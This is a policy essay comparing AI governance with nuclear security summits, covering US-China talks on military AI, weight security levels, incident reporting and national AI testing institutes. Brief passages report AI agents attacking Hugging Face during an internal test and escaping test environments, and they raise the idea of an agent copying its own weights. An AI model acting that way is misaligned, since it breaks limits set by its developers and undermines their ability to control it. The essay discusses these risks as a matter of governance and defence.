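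This went further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two descriptions of it differ. Involving a person in every military decision would require an army to change much more than involving one only in major actions, and the second rule would let a drone choose small targets by itself. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be checked, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

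The understanding also did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but did not mention the military, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin did put another sensitive matter in writing, issuing a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

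Trump's position was unclear. He said he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. He may have meant that two governments can agree on rules without an international body, but he didn't say what those rules would be.

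The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had confirmed the formal round of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade talks. In a Caixin column published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place on the 27th, and neither government appears to have announced a result by 3 December.

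In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips in other countries. This access had let them rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, Mint reported, so the official in charge of the dialogue was also tightening the restrictions. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained about the rule and about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

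Military talks between the United States and China had been more regular. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times. Progress on a written agreement to prevent accidents was still slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft are a much older problem than those between AI systems, and the dangers are easier to describe. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in December.

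## Which parts of AI could be handled as nuclear security was?

Some work on AI resembles what governments did at the nuclear summits: guarding unreleased model weights against theft, reporting serious incidents, and building national testing bodies. A government could promise to do any of these in its own country and show at a later summit that it had done so, while giving away little to a rival. These tasks are modest, and none would slow the development of AI. But several scholars doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide at all, and some of their objections apply even to these tasks.

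### The case against nuclear lessons

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn argue against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold, but AI has no input that is as easy to control. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

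AI's many uses are a good reason not to restrict it the way governments restrict weapons. But research reactors had ordinary uses too, and the nuclear summits dealt with their fuel without stopping the research. Horowitz and Kahn also play down the worry that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They point out that more physics PhDs make such weapons easier to acquire, and that governments don't regulate degrees like weapons. The comparison seems weak, because a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas a company can offer the same model to millions of people at once.

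Their point about inputs is stronger. They compare the non-proliferation system to an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They think chips don't qualify, because smugglers already get around export controls and Chinese companies could eventually catch up, so the controls only gain time. An unreleased model is easier to withhold than a chip, because at first only its developer can supply it. That may last only a few months, but governments could plan how to use that time.

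There is also no clear line between having AI and not having it, which limits what a summit can celebrate. No country could leave a list of countries with AI the way Argentina left the list of countries with HEU. Most AI pledges therefore have to be about conduct, which is harder to check than whether a vault still holds HEU.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on existing regulators and on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That makes sense for AI in aircraft, banks or hospitals, but somebody would still have to watch what developers do before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no sector regulator had a product to examine.

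In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons looks at narrower versions of the analogy. She compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide almost alone to release a model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against concentrated authority. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer mainly to investors. She also compares AI with "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. She thinks surety is much harder for AI because governments lock their warheads away, while AI companies make money by distributing their models widely.

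This argument is convincing for models on sale, but a company can still secure a model it hasn't released. Gibbons recommends something similar, with stricter security around tests and perhaps delays before the most capable models reach the public.

Others worry that nuclear comparisons are too reassuring. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, they can make the nuclear control system look more successful than it was. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks more broadly that people take comfort from stories that ended fairly well, such as an arms race that governments managed, although nothing guarantees a similar ending this time. His warning also applies to the nuclear summits, because their successes in Chile and Ukraine are easier to remember than the military stocks they did not cover.

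### Learning from the differences

In her review of this literature, Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. She writes that nuclear strategy gives researchers precise terms for rivalry between states, nuclear failures show what to avoid, and bold proposals from the 1940s make equally bold ideas for AI easier to discuss.

Her best examples are the failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so governments shouldn't expect rivals to accept an AI scheme that locks in one country's lead. Soviet spies also got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Toby Ord, whom she cites, concludes that an AI laboratory can't count on a long secret lead to give it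 time to make its system safe.

The argument could justify almost any analogy, because if we can learn from both similarities and differences, no comparison can fail. The differences are informative only when a writer says which one matters and what follows from it. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI, so her sample probably leans towards people who find nuclear history helpful.

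Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks nuclear methods could help if dangerous AI takes large resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI poses little risk, he would leave it mostly to private standards, like the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to make, he sees genetic engineering as the better guide. A dangerous ability may take large resources at first and become easy to reproduce once open-weight models catch up. A nuclear-style rule would then suit only the early months, and a different approach would have to replace it.

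Genetic engineering also produced a successful pledge. In the 1970s, scientists worried that recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might create dangerous microbes. Laboratories everywhere voluntarily stopped certain experiments until about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on precautions. Vermeer attributes the pause's success to a small community discussing narrow technical questions. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had made the first babies from edited embryos, researchers called for another moratorium, but the field was larger by then and people disagreed about the ethics. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development fared worse, since even many of its signatories ignored it. These cases suggest that AI pledges are more likely to work if they cover locks, logs and tests than if they address the future of humanity.

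In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the Vienna historian Röhrlich argues that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. She is answering another common objection, that nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind and AI has none. Most proliferation crises were quarrels about where the line lay, and governments adopted the safeguards they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. She also thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb.

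She is probably right about non-proliferation. Her point applies less to nuclear security, because no government at the summits argued that thieves should have HEU. But even the 20 percent line is a convention, since uranium's properties don't change abruptly at that enrichment. Governments chose a workable number and kept to it, and they could likewise choose a workable definition of an AI incident and keep to that.

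In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, the nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) think that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Countries needn't choose between the two, since most of the nuclear summits' successes were also national decisions. The tasks below would depend on national decisions too.

### Guarding model weights

In 2024, the RAND researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the best-known study of weight security. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in the software that serves customers. It also sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

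| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
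| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

Nuclear regulators work in much the same way. They describe the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, known as the "design basis threat", and demand stricter protection for more dangerous material. At The Hague in 2014, 35 countries jointly pledged to follow the IAEA's security recommendations and invite outside reviews, and China and India joined later. In these reviews, experts assembled by the IAEA from other countries study the host's rules, visit sites and write a confidential report. The pledge is a better model for AI than the removals were, because it covers material that a country intends to keep.

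At an AI summit, a government might pledge that, by the next summit, every developer in its country will protect its most capable unreleased models at security level 3 or 4. The companies would do the work, and the government would need a law or a contract to hold them to it. To check, the national cyber security agency could have a team try to steal a dummy file from the servers that hold the model weights. The government would announce whether the team had succeeded and keep the details secret.

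Some commitments and rules on protecting model weights already exist. Companies promised in Seoul to invest in protecting unreleased weights, and California requires the largest developers to describe how they do it. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have to say which attackers they are defending against. Google DeepMind has used RAND's security levels to set its own security goals. But companies still have a lot of say in how much protection is enough. When Anthropic introduced stronger protection in May 2025, it did not aim to stop the most sophisticated insiders.

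A pledge would add most at the highest security levels. Developers already have a commercial reason to keep out ordinary criminals, so a promise to reach level 2 would add little, like Chile's listing of uranium that had already left the country. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach level 5 without years of work and help from national security agencies. Governments could promise that help without weakening their position against rival states.

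The parallel fails in several ways, and the most serious is probably that the likely thief is different. Guards at the nuclear sites covered by the summits worried about terrorists and smugglers, whereas a rival state has the most to gain from stealing a frontier model. Two governments could each promise to guard their own companies' model weights while trying to steal the other's, and they would hardly invite each other's experts to review their defences. Hatz cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied past American cooperation on nuclear safety and found that sharing complex security technology required a high degree of trust. Peer review might therefore work between Britain and Japan but not between the United States and China.

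Vermeer also warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling who has software or model weights, because American controls on encryption eventually failed. His warning applies mostly to governments that want to stop people from publishing. Cryptographers wanted to share their methods, but a company with a secret model wants to keep it secret, and a government would be helping it do that.

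A thief can steal a model by copying it, so nothing goes missing. Nuclear thefts have also been hard to detect, and in nearly all the known thefts of HEU or plutonium, nobody had noticed the loss before the police seized the material. But the police could put that material back under guard, whereas a thief who has copied a model may have sent it anywhere.

Protecting a model's weights from theft also becomes less useful over time, because open-weight models soon catch up. A thief gains only a few months' head start, though even that could matter a great deal to defenders who are repairing software.

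RAND's levels also deal mainly with human attackers. But OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment, and an agent with enough access might one day copy its own weights. Developers would have to treat their models somewhat like untrustworthy employees. Nuclear sites have long experience of guarding against insiders. Many require two people to be present when anyone handles weapons-usable material, and a developer could require two people to approve any transfer of weights.

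### Reporting incidents

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database lets governments tell one another about nuclear and other radioactive material that someone has lost, stolen or held illegally. About 145 states take part, all voluntarily. They reported 4,390 incidents from 1993 through 2024, including 147 in 2024. Fewer than one in ten had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, and many of the rest were mishaps such as a lost industrial gauge or radioactive scrap metal. Participating governments see the details, and the public gets a yearly summary.

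For AI, each government could promise that by a set date it will require its developers to report defined incidents to a national office within, say, three days. The office would send a summary to a shared database. Europe and some American states already require incident reports, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for warnings. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025 and also collects incidents from the news. But no government has to send reports to a worldwide database.

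Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, suggests that AI companies could start evaluating each other's models without governments. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he recalls the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Public support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect plants and spread lessons from accidents. Bhardwaj thinks AI companies are similarly vulnerable to one another's mistakes and could adopt mutual evaluation with the state as a backstop. He accepts that such a scheme might turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise.

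Most American electricity companies served separate regions, so one could admit a mistake to another without losing customers, an advantage he doesn't discuss. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The damage that one AI company's accident does to the others also seems smaller so far. According to Digi24, the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure, and companies under little pressure have less reason to admit mistakes.

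Nobody could prove that a country had reported everything. In 2023 only 31 states reported any incident to the IAEA, and the others could have had good security or poor detection. The agency partly makes up for this by asking governments to confirm incidents that it finds in the press. The operators of an AI database could do the same, because victims, journalists and independent researchers would often know about an incident. A three-day deadline that begins when a company discovers an incident would not have made OpenAI report the July attack any earlier, so the pledge should also require developers to keep logs and monitor their agents while they run.

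A reporting duty needs a definition of an incident, which is easier to write for nuclear material than for AI. A missing container is an incident no matter who took it, but people try to misuse AI systems thousands of times a day, and most attempts fail. Hatz cites a proposal that developers settle in advance which events they will report. Governments could start with a narrow category, such as any case in which a model gets into a computer system that the model's operator had no permission to enter, whether or not anyone is harmed. That definition would have covered the July attack, while one that required injuries would not. The reports would also need to leave out the technical details of an attack until somebody had fixed the weakness, or hackers could use the database to learn how to repeat it.

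One government could begin on its own. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) recommends a Cold War method called graduated reciprocation, in which one power takes a small voluntary step and keeps urging the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to try, since it emphasizes military advantage less and trails the United States and China in AI. Incident reporting suits the method because the first government to publish its reports loses very little. Europe has fewer frontier developers to report on, but foreign companies that sell their models there must follow its rules.

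### Building testing bodies

China, India, Japan and South Korea each promised a nuclear security training centre at the first nuclear summit. Japan set one up at Tokai the same year, and South Korea opened its centre in 2014. China's, which the United States helped to build, opened in Beijing in March 2016, two weeks before the last summit. The centres teach guards, regulators and customs officers how to protect nuclear material and detect smuggling, and the IAEA has run a network linking them since 2012. Anyone could check that a country had kept its pledge by visiting the centre, though a course certificate doesn't prove that the graduate's site is secure.

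The AI counterparts are national institutes that test models for dangerous abilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In joint tests, several institutes examined the same models, first on general questions, then in several languages, and in 2025 on agents. One early finding was that small differences in procedure can change a result, which is useful for governments to know before they base a rule on a test score.

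The network has made more progress on methods than on decisions. No member has agreed to act on another's results, and China is not a member, although it has its own AI safety association. Members' purposes have also shifted with their governments. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the end of that year the network also dropped "safety" from its title and became a network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The new names suggest that a pledge to "have an institute" is too loose, though they don't prove that the work has changed.

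A tighter pledge would specify a budget, a number of technical staff and a deadline for publishing results on each major model sold in the country. Other institutes could repeat some of the tests. The IAEA's network of analytical laboratories is a closer parallel to this than the training centres, because several laboratories can measure samples of the same material and the agency can check whether their results agree. If two AI institutes got very different results from the same model, they would learn that at least one method was faulty.

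Nuclear security training centres did not need permission to teach, but an AI testing institute needs companies to hand over their models, and most of the companies that agreed to do this at Bletchley were slow to follow through. A government that sets up an institute without a legal right of access has therefore provided only part of what it needs. Most countries have no frontier developer to compel, but they could make access a condition of sale or study open-weight models, which requires no permission.

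The absence of China is harder to fix. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) urges specialists to do the technical work on verifying AI limits now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The results helped their governments settle how to verify a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. American and Chinese institutes could start smaller by running the same tests on the same open-weight model and comparing results, which would expose no company's secrets.
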